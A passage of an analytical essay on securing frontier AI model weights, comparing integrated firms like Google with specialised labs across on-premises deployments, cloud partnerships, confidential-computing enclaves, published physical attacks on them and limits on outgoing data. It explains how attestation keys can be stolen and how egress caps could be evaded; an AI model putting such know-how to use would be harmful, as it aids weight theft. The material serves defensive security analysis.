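A company that sells a model worldwide also has a commercial reason to spread copies across continents. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), a scoping paper from the American think tank, explains that answering users from nearby makes a service faster and cuts the cost of moving data. In 2025 Google Cloud had more than 40 regions, each a group of data centres in one part of the world. Not every region runs every Gemini model, but speed and data costs are steady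 reasons to add more. Training can happen almost anywhere, so a company that wants to protect a model during that stage can choose one remote site.

A product normally sends its requests to a central service and gets answers back, so the Gmail team need not have a copy of Gemini. Under this arrangement, a new product adds traffic without adding people who handle the weights, which weakens any argument based only on the number of products.

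Important products need their own versions of a model, which makes the weights harder to protect. Google has said that AI Overviews and AI Mode run on versions of Gemini customised for Search. Engineers start from a full set of weights, and further training, compression and testing can each leave behind another valuable file. When the service runs slowly or gives wrong answers, someone has to investigate the machines that hold the weights. The risk depends more on how many of Google's teams work this close to the files than on its headcount or number of products, but outsiders don't know that number.

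### When a shared layer fails

Teams in large companies share systems for logging in, storing code, deploying it to servers, and issuing encryption keys. Sharing them saves money and makes rules easier to enforce, but an attacker who takes over one of these systems may be able to reach everything that depends on it, including whatever protects the weights.

Google has shared its code internally more widely than most companies. Two of its engineers, Rachel Potvin and Josh Levenberg, wrote in 2016 that about 95% of the company's software developers worked in a single repository of about two billion lines of code. Most of these developers could see most of the code, though Google restricted access to certain sensitive files.

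In June 2025, someone changed a policy in the system that Google uses to check and authorise requests to its cloud, leaving blank fields in the new version. Google's databases copied it around the world within seconds. The software that read it crashed in region after region, and services from cloud storage to Gmail failed for hours. The fault blocked requests and gave nobody unauthorised access, but an attacker able to make changes in such a system might reach just as far, and might choose to leave the services running.

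An intruder can also break into a neglected system and move from there to more valuable ones, as Russian state hackers did when they used an old Microsoft test account to reach executives' email. Defenders have to find every forgotten account before an intruder does, and a company with decades of products and acquisitions has more of them than one founded in 2021.

Shared systems also let a company fix a weakness everywhere at once. Google told the journalist Brian Krebs in 2018 that none of its more than 85,000 employees had been phished on their work accounts since early 2017, when it began requiring physical security keys. Google also has a check, Binary Authorization for Borg, that can refuse to run a program in its data centres unless a second person has reviewed the code and an approved system has built it. With that check in place, an attacker needs more than one engineer's hijacked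 account to put a weight-copying program on a server.

A lab that rents its computing still depends on shared systems. If Anthropic runs Claude on Google Cloud, it relies on some of the same login, authorisation and key-management systems as Google's own services, but has less control over them than Google does. It also relies on Amazon's and Microsoft's systems. A specialised lab does avoid the risk that comes with running its own advertising business, phone software or office suite. How much safer that makes it depends on how well Google separates those businesses from the systems underneath its cloud.

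### Gemini on customers' premises

Google lets some customers run Gemini in their own buildings through Google Distributed Cloud, a version of its cloud installed on the customer's site. In 2025 Google planned to make Gemini 2.5 Pro the first proprietary frontier model available this way, even at "air-gapped" sites with no connection to the outside world, according to TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support*. Gemini 2.5 Pro was Google's strongest general model at the time. OpenAI and Anthropic did not then support such installations of their latest models.

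The customers are typically governments, banks and other organisations that cannot or will not put their data in a public cloud. Google Cloud offers the system on Nvidia's Blackwell hardware, in sizes from a single server to hundreds of racks. Google manages the infrastructure, but the customer controls the building, the guards and who has physical access to the machines.

Confidential computing is the main protection for the weights. Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* includes training material on protecting both the weights and the customer's prompts while the model runs. The weights go into a confidential virtual machine, a software-defined computer inside a hardware-protected area, and attestation uses SGX, a security feature of some Intel processors. The protection has to prevent the customer from copying the model and Google from reading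 the customer's data.

In 2026 Google went further with Cirrascale, an American company that rents out AI computing and advertises Gemini on the customer's own infrastructure, connected or air-gapped. VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026) quotes Cirrascale's Dave Driggers as saying that Google does not own the hardware and that "it is completely outside of Google". He also said that customers get the actual model rather than a cut-down version.

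According to VentureBeat's headline, the model vanishes when someone pulls the plug. Ordinary memory does lose its contents without power, so a thief who unplugged and stole the server would not get the working copy. Stored copies would still need encryption, with the key kept elsewhere.

Someone who leaves the server running and has months to study it is a more serious threat than a burglar. A rogue technician in one of Google's own data centres has only a short visit, under cameras, and a supervisor who expects the machine back in service. A rogue employee at a customer's site that runs Gemini may have far more time, and works under security rules that Google does not write. Makers of commercial AI chips do not design against physical attacks, according to the draft SL5 standard, so the protection is weakest against the attacks this employee is best placed to carry out. A government ministry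 or a large bank is unlikely to steal Gemini as an institution, but Google cannot vet everyone such a customer employs.

Specialised labs have made similar exceptions. OpenAI announced in January 2025 that it would install one of its reasoning models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. But Los Alamos is one heavily guarded site, while Google sells its on-premises model as a regular product that scales to hundreds of racks, and already has the sales and support staff to supply many customers. If such sales grow, each new customer site will hold another full copy of a strong model.

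### Small models on phones and in browsers

There are far more copies on consumer devices, but they are far less valuable. Google puts Gemini Nano, its smallest Gemini model, on some Android phones and in the Chrome browser. The first versions had 1.8 billion and 3.25 billion weights. In 2024 hobbyists extracted a Nano model from a test version of Chrome and posted it online. Google could hardly have prevented this, because the file was on the hobbyists' own computers.

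Apple has published unusual detail about its equivalents. Two of the five models it announced in June 2026 run on the device, one with 3 billion weights and the other with 20 billion. A phone cannot keep 20 billion weights in its working memory, so Apple stores the whole model in flash memory, the phone's long-term storage, and loads only 1 to 4 billion weights for a given request.

Device models add little to the case that integrated firms are harder to defend. Frontier models don't fit on phones, so stealing a device model does not directly expose the strongest weights. A stolen device model can still reveal some of the developer's design choices, and if it was trained on a stronger model's answers, it has some of that model's skill.

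### What Apple gets from Google

In January 2026, Google (2026) and Apple jointly announced that the next generation of Apple's models would build on Gemini and Google's cloud technology. The companies did not disclose the financial terms, but *Apple’s Foundation Models Will Be Gemini*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI, cites press reports that Google had modified a 1.2-trillion-weight Gemini model to run on Apple's servers, for about $1 billion a year.

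The Information's *Apple Can ‘Distill’ Google’s Big Gemini Model* (2026) reported in March that Apple had "complete access to the Gemini model in its own data center facilities" and could use that access to produce smaller models. It cited a person with direct knowledge of the arrangement. That would put a very large Google model in another company's data centres.

Full access to a model allows more effective distillation than a rival could manage with only a chatbot's answers. According to The Information, as quoted in MacTech's *Apple can now distill Gemini to customize it for Siri* (2026), Apple's smaller model could also learn to imitate Gemini's internal computations. To do this, a developer compares the two models at intermediate steps and adjusts the smaller one to match. This requires either the larger model's weights or unusual access that exposes its intermediate computations.

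Apple described the arrangement differently in June. Amar Subramanya, its vice-president for AI, said that Apple had trained four of its five new models with its own data and refined them using outputs from Gemini frontier models, according to MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026). Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, said that Apple used none of the models that Google deploys to its customers. These statements don't confirm that Apple had a copy of Gemini on its servers during development, but Apple could have collected the outputs by running one there. The claim that Apple held Gemini's weights rests on press reports, and neither company has publicly explained what would have protected the weights on Apple's servers.

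The fifth model, AFM 3 Cloud Pro, is the strongest, and Subramanya put its quality on a par with Gemini frontier models. By contrast, it runs on Nvidia chips in Google's cloud. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains how the company keeps control there. Apple's devices trust only software that Apple has approved. Apple keeps a tamper-evident ledger of every Google machine in the system, and it requires at least two roots of trust from independent suppliers for the components that could do the most damage. It does not rely on confidential computing alone, but also sets out to verify all the software from the firmware up.

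Hardware that hides users' prompts from Google's administrators should also hide the weights beside them, but Apple hasn't promised that it will. Apple also said in June that the full set of protections would arrive gradually over the summer. Even so, it has published much more detail about how it protects its users on Google's machines than either company has about how Apple would protect Gemini.

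### Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models

Microsoft may have rights to more frontier weights than any company except the developers themselves. It invested early in OpenAI and ran its models on Azure, and in return received broad rights to its technology. Under the terms OpenAI published in October 2025, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research, including models intended only for internal use, last until 2030 at the latest. Model weights, architecture and the code for running models don't count as research under these terms, and Microsoft retains its rights to them separately.

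OpenAI and Microsoft revised their deal in April 2026. According to OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership*, Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products continues through 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI may now serve all its products from any cloud. The published terms do not list which weight files Microsoft stores, and a licence to use a model does not necessarily mean holding a copy of its weights. But Azure has served OpenAI's leading models for years, so Microsoft's machines have certainly held the weights of some of the strongest models OpenAI has released. Protecting those weights depends on Microsoft's own security and any conditions the companies have agreed in private.

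This supports the case against integrated firms, because Microsoft must guard another developer's models while also running Windows, Office and a public cloud. It is also a concern for specialised labs, because the weights belong to OpenAI. OpenAI is also adding suppliers. Directions on Microsoft (2026), a research firm that follows the company, reports that OpenAI arranged in 2025 to run services on Google's cloud. In February 2026 OpenAI chose Amazon's cloud to distribute Frontier, its platform for managing AI agents, and planned to buy 2 gigawatts of capacity on Amazon's Trainium chips. If OpenAI serves a frontier model through all three clouds, the model's weights will be on the machines of three companies that develop competing models.

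Microsoft also announced in November 2026 that companies could license the weights of its MAI models and adapt them, but run them only in Azure (Dobler, 2026, *Microsoft lässt Kunden die Gewichte seiner KI-Modelle anpassen*). The customised model runs in the customer's own Azure account, and Microsoft does not publish the weights (Maldonado, 2026, *MAI Licensed Weights, los modelos de Microsoft en tu Azure*). This design is more cautious than Google's on-premises product because the files stay on machines that Microsoft runs, even though the customer can change the model. The remaining risk depends on how much the customer's administrators can do inside their account and how many customised versions Microsoft hosts.

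### Data centres abroad

A company can keep a copy of its model weights in-house and still put it under another government's laws. In May 2025 President Trump announced agreements with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia to build frontier AI data centres there. Brookings warns that a host government may have legal powers to make companies disclose data or change how they operate, and that even a close ally's laws need not match American interests. A government that wanted the weights could use those powers instead of breaking in.

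The risk depends on which weights the site holds. Since training can happen almost anywhere, a company can keep unfinished and internal models at home and send abroad only those it already serves to the public. Brookings is therefore most concerned about sites that develop frontier models, where both research and training take place. It also expects the risk to depend on the host country and on whether the site's operator is an American or a foreign cloud company. An integrated firm that runs its own foreign data centre is at less risk here than a lab that rents from a local operator. OpenAI, for example, is a partner in a campus in Abu Dhabi that the Emirati company G42 is building.

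Sites abroad can also be attacked. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services facilities in the Middle East, cut their power and set off fire-suppression systems that caused water damage. The risk of theft comes afterwards, when strangers may come in to clear the debris and carry equipment out, so encrypted drives and remote control of the keys matter more at such sites.

The Brookings paper sets out questions for a nine-month project, which the charity Google.org helps fund. It does not yet estimate how likely these threats are, and it cites no case of a government seizing model weights.

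### Two leaks that began with outsiders

Model weights have leaked through copies given to outsiders. On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with between 7 billion and 65 billion weights. Researchers at universities, in government and in civil society could apply for the weights, and Meta sent them only to those it approved, for non-commercial research only. About a week after the announcement, someone posted a link to download the weights on the message board 4chan.

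Meta asked websites to take copies down, but it could not recall the files. By mid-March the programmer Georgi Gerganov had released software that ran the smaller versions on a laptop, and Stanford researchers had adapted one to follow instructions. Meta later published the next generation, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download.

The other leak came in late January 2024, when an anonymous user uploaded a model called "miqu-1-70b" to Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Users noticed that its answers closely resembled those of models from Mistral, a French AI developer. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, soon confirmed on X that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked a compressed, watermarked version of an old model, which Mistral had built on Llama 2 and shared with a few selected customers.

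Neither leaked model was the strongest of its day, and Mistral's was already out of date when it appeared. Neither leak involved a break-in at the developer. The weakness was that recipients got an ordinary file they could run anywhere and copy as often as they liked. A watermark may help trace a copy, but it doesn't prevent copying. The leaks are a better guide to how often weights will escape under licences that hand over plain files than to how often they will escape from the copies of Gemini on customers' premises, which are much better protected.

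The two cases also suggest no simple link between leaks and ownership of the stack. Meta owned data centres and huge consumer products, while Mistral was a start-up less than a year old. LLaMA leaked because Meta wanted researchers to have the model and trusted them not to share it, as a small lab might have done, not because of Meta's size or social networks. Integrated firms are more exposed to this kind of leak only to the extent that they supply more partners and customers.

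### Walling off the best weights

An integrated firm can reply that it doesn't have to treat all its weights alike. It can keep its newest and strongest model in an isolated cluster used only by a small research group, run older or smaller models in its products, put only tiny ones on devices, and refuse to license anything near the frontier. Its products would still have a large attack surface, but the weights exposed there would be worth much less. In the earlier arithmetic, this lowers the chance that an intrusion into a product team leads to the firm's best weights.

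The reply is sound for models that a company keeps to itself, but holding back the best model is expensive when that model is also the product. Google's search business brought in $63.35 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and its cloud business sells Gemini to companies that could switch to a competitor. If Google held back its strongest model for a year while others sold theirs, it would lose some of those customers, and with them some of the revenue that pays for its security.

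A sealed cluster also wastes equipment. Suppose a company needs 80,000 chips to serve customers at midday but only 40,000 at night. If it uses one fleet for everything, it can train on the 40,000 chips that become free each evening. If it trains only in a sealed cluster, it must find other work for those chips or leave them idle, and it must buy a separate set for the cluster. Flexible use of one fleet is among the main economic attractions of owning the full stack, so an integrated firm that seals off training gives up part of the benefit of integration.

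At an egress limit of one megabit per second, transferring a one-terabyte model would take about three months, so a company that wants to move the model out for release next week needs an approved exception. If it updates its product every few weeks, it needs an exception each time, and an attacker can study the routine.

The public model sits outside the firm's security perimeter, so the perimeter's value depends on how far ahead the internal model is. A thief who copies the public model, the easier target, misses the most valuable part if the internal model is far ahead, but gets nearly everything if it is only weeks ahead. Competition tends to shorten that lead.

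Specialised labs face the same choice with less freedom. Anthropic sells little besides Claude, so it has a strong reason to release its best model and offer it through every large cloud. Google has advertising revenue and could afford to keep a dangerous model off the market for longer. It could also store the weights it serves in fewer places, because it decides where its own products run. But these are policy choices, and while Google's business depends on putting Gemini across its products, it is under pressure to release models sooner and serve them from more places.

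## The case that technical barriers can replace ownership

Both arguments so far assume that whoever runs a machine can access the weights on it. If hardware can hide the weights from the operator, and the network is too slow to copy them out, a lab could rent machines from a competitor without trusting the competitor's staff, and it would matter little who owned the stack.

This view suits how the industry already works. Anthropic runs Claude on several companies' machines, OpenAI is adding suppliers, and Google puts Gemini in its customers' buildings. All three need their weights to stay secret on hardware that others control. That secrecy depends on how well the barriers hold against the hardware's operator, who is better placed than anyone else to attack them.

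### Sending weights to an untrusted machine

Confidential computing is the main barrier, and it has to protect the weights while a chip is using them unencrypted. Cryptographers have methods for calculating with encrypted numbers, but *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), the NCC Group review of Google's service, estimates that running a modern AI model takes millions to billions of times more work than the simple tasks those methods can handle. Confidential computing instead decrypts the numbers, but only inside an area that the hardware walls off from the rest of the machine, called a trusted execution environment or enclave. The machine's operating system cannot read the enclave's memory, and debugging tools do not work inside it.

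Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes how a lab could protect a model this way. (Pattern Labs has since renamed itself Irregular.) The design assumes that an attacker already controls everything outside the enclave, including the host machine, the cloud network and the storage. It works roughly as follows:

1. The lab encrypts the finished weights and puts the files in ordinary cloud storage, where a thief could copy them but not use them.
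2. The lab and the provider agree on a program that will load and run the model. The program contains no secrets, so both can read its source code. Each can also build it independently and compare the results, which stops either from slipping in an extra function.
3. The provider starts the program inside an enclave, whose only connection to the outside is one predefined channel through the host.
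4. The enclave generates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private. The hardware fingerprints the program and the software that started it, then signs a document containing the fingerprints and the public key. This signed document is the attestation.
5. The enclave sends the attestation to a service that holds the key to the weights. The service checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with the versions that the lab has approved. If they match, it encrypts the weights' key with the enclave's public key and sends it back. The host passes the message along but cannot read it.
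6. The enclave decrypts the weights, runs the model and sends out only the answers.

In step 6 the weights have to reach the accelerator, a separate piece of hardware from the main processor. If the accelerator has its own protected area, the weights can stay encrypted until they are inside it, and the main processor only forwards them. An enclave on the main processor can also decrypt the weights and encrypt them again for the accelerator. If the accelerator has no protected area, engineers can attach it to the processor's enclave as an extension, but the weights then cross the connection unencrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this approach "not airtight".

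### Who holds the key

The lab's choice of key service in step 5 can undo all the other protection. The provider's own key management system is the most convenient choice and often supports enclaves already, but using it leaves the provider holding both the encrypted weights and the means to decrypt them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that the provider, or anyone who took over the lab's administrator account there, could change the access rules and decrypt the weights without breaking into the enclave.

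A lab can run the key service on its own machines instead. This stops the provider from changing the rules, but the lab has to build the service well, secure its connection to the enclave and check attestations correctly. The strictest option is to generate the key inside the enclave and never let it out. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND's SL4 and SL5 effectively require this, although some current enclaves have no permanent storage for a key. For an especially dangerous model, a lab could also keep the key service offline except when a machine needs to load the weights.

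The lab also has to keep its list of approved programs up to date. If it retires a faulty version of a program but leaves it on the list, an attacker could start the old version, receive the key in the normal way and then exploit the fault.

Someone also has to verify the hardware's signature, preferably not the company the renter is guarding against. Independent checking has become easier. In June 2026, Lugani and Narjala announced in *Verifiable, private AI* that customers of Confidential Space, a Google Cloud product for pooling sensitive data, could have Intel check the environment before any key is released. The certificate company DigiCert also provides attestation independent of Google's own, according to InfoQ (2026). But in a survey by IDC and an industry consortium, cited in a VentureBeat article on Nvidia's latest hardware, 84% of respondents had difficulty validating attestations.

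Even if the check is perfect, the lab must still trust the chip's maker. Anderson and colleagues note that whoever designs and builds the hardware can always add a hidden way to extract data. If a lab runs its model on Nvidia GPUs in Google's data centre, Google would need a flaw in another company's product, or that company's help, to get past the enclave. If the lab uses Google's TPUs, Google both runs the data centre and designed the accelerator. Confidential computing is therefore most useful to a renter when the cloud operator did not also make the barrier.

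### What the enclave leaves out

The Pattern Labs and Anthropic design covers only inference, when a finished model answers requests. Developers have the most copies of the weights in the most places during inference, so the design addresses much of the exposure that makes integrated firms hard to defend. But a stolen backup or old checkpoint would defeat it, and researchers need the weights in a form they can experiment on.

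Pattern Labs and Anthropic mention two remedies for the training stage but do not develop them. A lab could train on heavily protected machines, encrypt the final version, and then destroy every unencrypted copy. Or it could train inside enclaves from the start, so that even its own staff never had direct access to the weights. The second remedy is much harder, because the chips would have to protect data passing among thousands of accelerators without slowing it down too much. The two companies' design also does not cover the links between accelerators, although a frontier model needs many chips just to answer a question.

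### What today's accelerators offer

Nvidia's H100 was the first GPU with built-in confidential computing. Nvidia shipped the feature in July 2023, according to *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, an April 2026 explainer by elsiejang1 that relies on public documents. The explainer lists several limits of the H100. The chip protects its memory with access rules but doesn't encrypt it, some messages between the CPU and the GPU are readable, and the timing of data transfers could leak information.

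Nvidia's next generation of chips, Blackwell, can also encrypt traffic between GPUs. VentureBeat describes Vera Rubin NVL72, which Nvidia announced at the CES trade show in January 2026, as the first system to offer confidential computing across a whole rack. The rack has 72 GPUs and 36 main processors, and the hardware encrypts every connection among them. Protecting a whole rack matters more to a frontier lab than protecting a single chip, because a rack can hold a very large model.

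| Accelerator | Protection for weights in use | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Hopper (H100) | Protected area and attestation on the GPU itself | No encryption of GPU memory; no support for large training runs in this mode |
| Nvidia Blackwell | Also encrypts traffic between GPUs | Relies on an enclave in the host processor |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin NVL72 | Encrypts all links within a rack | Short track record |
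| AMD Instinct | Host's enclave extends to the GPU over an encrypted link | GPU has no enclave of its own |
| Google TPUs before 8tx | Root of trust and secure start-up on the newest chips | No confidential mode for cloud customers |
| Google TPU 8tx | AMD host encrypts its memory and the data it sends to the TPU | Announced November 2026, listed as "coming soon"; not for large training runs |
| Amazon Trainium | Amazon's Nitro system isolates the machine and attests its software | No memory encryption on the chip, as far as public documents show |

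Amazon designed Nitro, the system underneath its cloud servers, so that its own operators cannot log in to a customer's machine. It wrote this guarantee into its terms of service, and NCC Group reviewed the claims in 2023, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic note. This protects a lab's weights from an ordinary Amazon administrator, but the lab has to trust Amazon to have built Nitro as described. Amazon also designs the Trainium chip, so an Anthropic model running on Trainium depends on Amazon for the chip, the server and the data center.

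Anthropic trains and runs its models on chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, so how well its weights are protected depends on which chips hold them. It could keep its most valuable model on only the best-protected hardware, but that would leave less computing capacity for the model, and Anthropic rents so many kinds of machines to get more capacity.

### Do Google's TPUs have confidential computing?

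The explainer reports that they did not, citing a Google representative who confirmed this at an industry workshop in October 2025 and added that Google might plan to add the feature if demand grew. Google has since made statements that support the claim, but it also published a document that seems at first to contradict it.

That document, Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), was published a month after the workshop. It compares the hardened TPU platform behind Private AI Compute to an ordinary enclave. The service's main processors run in AMD enclaves, which encrypt memory. On the TPU machines, nobody can open a command line, only software that passes attestation runs, and data cannot leave unless a specific rule allows it. Google also lists the guards and barriers around its data centres as defences.

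Anderson and colleagues concluded that these measures would give users a high level of protection against malicious insiders. But Google runs the central systems that check whether software is genuine and control which machines may have a key. The researchers therefore found that user data could reach outsiders if Google "as a whole organization" decided to allow it, and they thought this was unavoidable.

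This weakness matters much less for Gemini's weights than for a customer's. Google already owns Gemini, so a system that stops any single rogue employee gives it most of the protection it needs. A rival lab that runs its own model on TPUs also wants protection from Google as a company, which Private AI Compute was never meant to provide.

Google's announcements in November 2026 largely settle the question. *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026) presents two new TPU systems. Google says the 8tx is its first cloud TPU with hardware-based confidential computing, according to the Korean news article *AMD, 구글 AI 반도체에 서버용 CPU 공급…AI 인프라 협력 확대* (박, 2026). If so, cloud customers did not have the feature on earlier TPUs, and the April claim holds for them. The claim needs qualifying for Google's own services, because Google had built something similar for internal use.

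The explainer is too hard on Google when it criticizes TPUs for having no memory encryption on the chip, because by its own account the H100 doesn't encrypt its memory either. The difference that matters to renters is that Nvidia sells a protected mode whose attestation they can check without relying on the cloud company.

The evidence suggests that designing its own chips did not by itself give a company confidential computing. Google has designed TPUs for more than a decade. According to the explainer, Google DeepMind listed TPUs with confidential computing among the measures for its highest security level as early as May 2024. By then, Nvidia had been shipping the feature on GPUs for almost a year, and anyone who rented the right machine could use it.

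The 8tx isn't entirely Google's own work either. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* reports that the 8tx pairs Google's TPU 8t chip with AMD processors instead of Axion, which Google designs and uses to host the ordinary 8t. TechRadar thinks the likely reason is that Google's audited software for confidential computing works only on x86 processors, which Intel and AMD make. This may be an advantage for customers, since a company other than Google supplies part of the barrier.

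Ownership could still help in the longer run, because a company that controls its chip designs can add protections that no supplier offers without waiting for enough customers to want them. But Google describes the 8tx as a product for governments and regulated businesses, some of which will run their own frontier models on it. Nvidia also started its work because of a customer. Based on these cases, buyers have done at least as much as owners to get protected accelerators built.

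### Private AI clouds

Private AI Compute is one of several services that commentators call private AI clouds. Apple announced the first large one, Private Cloud Compute, in 2024, and Meta built another to process WhatsApp messages with AI. They all aim to run a large model on a user's data without letting the operator read it.

The technology in a private AI cloud resembles what a lab would need to protect its weights, but it protects a different secret (users' data) from a different party (the company running the service). Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat keeping users' data secret and keeping the model secret as independent goals, and a service can meet either one without the other. In a private AI cloud, the user's phone checks the attestation before it sends a message, whereas protecting weights requires the lab's key service to check the attestation before it releases the decryption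 key. A company could get the first check right and still keep an unencrypted copy of the model in an ordinary storage folder.

Private clouds are still useful evidence because they show how much control a tenant can keep on someone else's machines. The best example is Apple's platform in Google's data centres, which runs on Intel processors and Nvidia Blackwell GPUs instead of Google's own TPUs, according to *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026). So Google used other companies' accelerators to give an important customer the strong guarantees it wanted.

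Apple also got Google to expose software that cloud companies normally keep private. The two companies wrote an open-source version of the host software, the layer that runs beneath customers' programs, so outsiders can inspect it. Apple says it will publish all the binaries (the finished programs) and give security researchers access to live machines in a research mode. It keeps the platform's attested keys in a separate enclave that has no contact with outside input, so a malicious request would have to get through another barrier to reach them.

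According to InfoQ, Apple still runs its original service on chips it designed and uses the Google platform in addition. A specialised lab has no such alternative. Most labs also have less influence over Google than Apple does, though the existing open-source host software could save them work.

### Attacks on protected servers

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack on the enclaves of current server processors. Using equipment that cost less than $1,000, they extracted secret keys from Intel's and AMD's latest enclaves on servers with DDR5, the newest memory in common use. In some cases these included the keys that sign attestations, taken from fully updated machines that Intel's checks still rated as trustworthy (The Hacker News, 2025).

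The researchers then used the stolen keys against Nvidia's confidential computing. They could run AI workloads with no protection while the attestation still looked valid. The GPU's protection depends partly on the host processor, so they did not need to break the GPU itself. For a lab that rents machines, this undermines step 5 of the procedure above, because the key service would receive a correct signature and send the key to an unprotected machine.

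Two similar attacks had appeared a few weeks earlier. Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, defeated Intel and AMD enclaves on servers with the older DDR4 memory, using about $50 of equipment. WireTap, also from Georgia Tech and Purdue, extracted an attestation key from an Intel enclave on the same kind of memory for under $1,000.

All three attacks require physical access to a server. According to the cryptographer Schneier (2025) in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, TEE.fail also requires control of the server's operating system and takes three minutes. None of the researchers took weights from a working AI service, and the attacks on keys do not show whether anyone could read a model directly from a GPU's memory. The attacks do show that the physical part of the barrier is cheap to defeat, and a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model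 cannot count on the $1,000 price of the equipment to deter a spy.

Neither Intel nor AMD plans to release a fix, according to SC Media. Both companies replied that their products are not meant to stop physical attacks, and Nvidia's documentation also excludes sophisticated physical attacks. This is consistent with what the companies had promised, but customers buy the technology partly to protect themselves from people inside the data centre. SecurityWeek describes its purpose as protecting data even from malicious insiders. The vendors' promise covers insiders who can only log in remotely, but not those who can also open the server.

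Software attacks have also worked on the same products, and a timeline at Unmitigated Risk lists several. In 2024, for example, HyperTheft extracted model weights by exploiting patterns in encrypted data. In February 2025 Google found a fault in how AMD checked its processors' internal code, which could have let an attacker load a malicious version. Makers can usually repair these faults with an update, and a lab's key service can then reject machines that have not installed it. No such update is coming for the physical attacks, so stopping them requires new hardware or keeping people away from the machines.

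For SL4, RAND requires enclaves to include protection against physical attack, and it noted in its 2024 study that GPUs lacked this protection. The 2025 studies suggest that the host processors do not have enough of it either.

### Why the building still matters

TEE.fail requires physical access to a server and control of the operating system underneath the customer's enclave. A data centre's operator already has both through its technicians and administrators, while an outside spy would have to get into the building and into the software. Confidential computing is therefore weakest against the operator, the party that a renter most wants it to exclude.

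The barrier still makes theft harder. Without it, a single administrator with the right permissions could copy weights remotely, perhaps from another country. The barrier means that theft requires both physical access to the machine and control of its host software. If the provider gives these jobs to different people, at least two of them have to cooperate. But the provider decides how strictly to separate the jobs, and a renter can't easily check.

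A renter can also make a stolen attestation key less useful. If a key service accepts any genuine processor, an attacker with a stolen key might get it to release the weights to their own server, since the signature would look right. Apple guards against this by keeping a ledger of every Google machine in its system and requiring attestations to come from a listed machine. It also uses two independent roots of trust, so a key stolen from one supplier's product should not be enough. An attacker would then have to tamper with one of the listed machines, which are in buildings that Google guards.

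The last line of defence is therefore physical security, and whoever controls it has an advantage that chips cannot yet provide. Google's document on Private AI Compute effectively acknowledges this by listing the physical security of its data centres among the system's protections. Google's own guards protect Gemini's weights, while a lab that rents space in a shared hall depends on its landlord's guards.

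This favours controlling the building over owning the chip design. xAI gets the same confidential computing from Nvidia as anyone else, but it decides who enters its data centres, as a lab that leased an entire site could. According to Vahdat, nearly 100 organisations use Google's TPUs, and some can now install them in their own data centres. Those customers control who enters, so the security of their weights depends less on Google, but the security of any Google model on the same machines would depend on the customer.

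If future chips could detect tampering and erase their keys, the building would matter less, and the case for technical barriers would be much stronger. The draft SL5 standard calls for such features, but standards bodies have only begun to address the subject. According to the explainer, NIST's guidance on confidential computing dates from February 2023, five months before Nvidia's first confidential GPU, and covers only main processors. The programme for NIST's July workshop (NIST, 2026) lists talks on enclaves whose attestation several parties check and on RAND's draft SL3 standard.

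### Limiting how fast weights can leave

Limits on outgoing data are the other main barrier, and they do not depend on enclaves. They work because weights are large and a model's answers are small. Copying two terabytes of weights takes about 4.4 hours at 1 gigabit per second, but about 185 days at 1 megabit per second.

A thief could complete the faster copy overnight. The slower one would take about 185 days, during which the defenders could notice the traffic and the model would lose value. If an attacker could compress the weights to a quarter of their size with a tolerable loss of quality, the slow copy would take about 46 days. An attacker who found ten exits, each with its own limit of 1 megabit per second, could copy the uncompressed weights in less than 19 days. The limit therefore has to apply to the combined traffic through all exits.

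A limit on outgoing data has to leave room for legitimate traffic. Suppose a site produces 100,000 tokens per second for its customers, at about four bytes each (both figures are invented). That is 3.2 megabits per second of plain text. If the lab sets the limit at twice that amount to allow for busy periods, a thief could use the spare 3.2 megabits per second to copy two terabytes in about 58 days. Pictures and video need far more bandwidth than text, so a site that generates them would need a much higher limit or would have to serve them from machines that hold a different model.

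A renter can set such limits too, but only some of them would still work if the provider were dishonest or compromised. The lab could program the enclave to count the bytes it sends out and stop at a certain rate. Attestation would confirm that the rule was in place, so the lab would not have to trust the provider to enforce it. But the rule runs inside the program that holds the weights, so an attacker who took over that program could switch it off.

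The lab could also set rules in the provider's network, for example by allowing its machines to contact only a few addresses and capping the traffic to each. These rules would catch an intruder who had got into the lab's systems but not the provider's. They would not stop the provider, or a hacker who controlled the provider's network, because the provider owns the equipment that enforces them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume that an attacker may control all the network resources around an enclave, and under that assumption these rules offer no protection.

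The strongest limit is a physical limit on the cables leaving the area that holds the weights, because it keeps working after the software behind it has failed. Whoever runs the site has to install and guard it, but a lab that leases a whole building might put its own equipment on the line or pay an outside inspector to check the landlord's equipment.

A physical limit on outgoing data is hard to apply in a shared data centre. Thousands of customers send data out of a large cloud site, so the operator can't cap the whole building at a few megabits per second. The limit has to cover every connection out of the machines that hold the weights, including connections to the rest of the site. Otherwise, a thief could move the weights to another customer's machine and send them out with that customer's traffic.

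Google has the same difficulty when it serves Gemini from data centres that also hold its cloud customers' machines, although it can rearrange its own network without asking anyone. A lab that rents a dedicated site has fewer kinds of traffic to sort through, so it may find this easier than a company that owns a shared one.

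## Whether a cloud provider's staff are a greater danger than a firm's own

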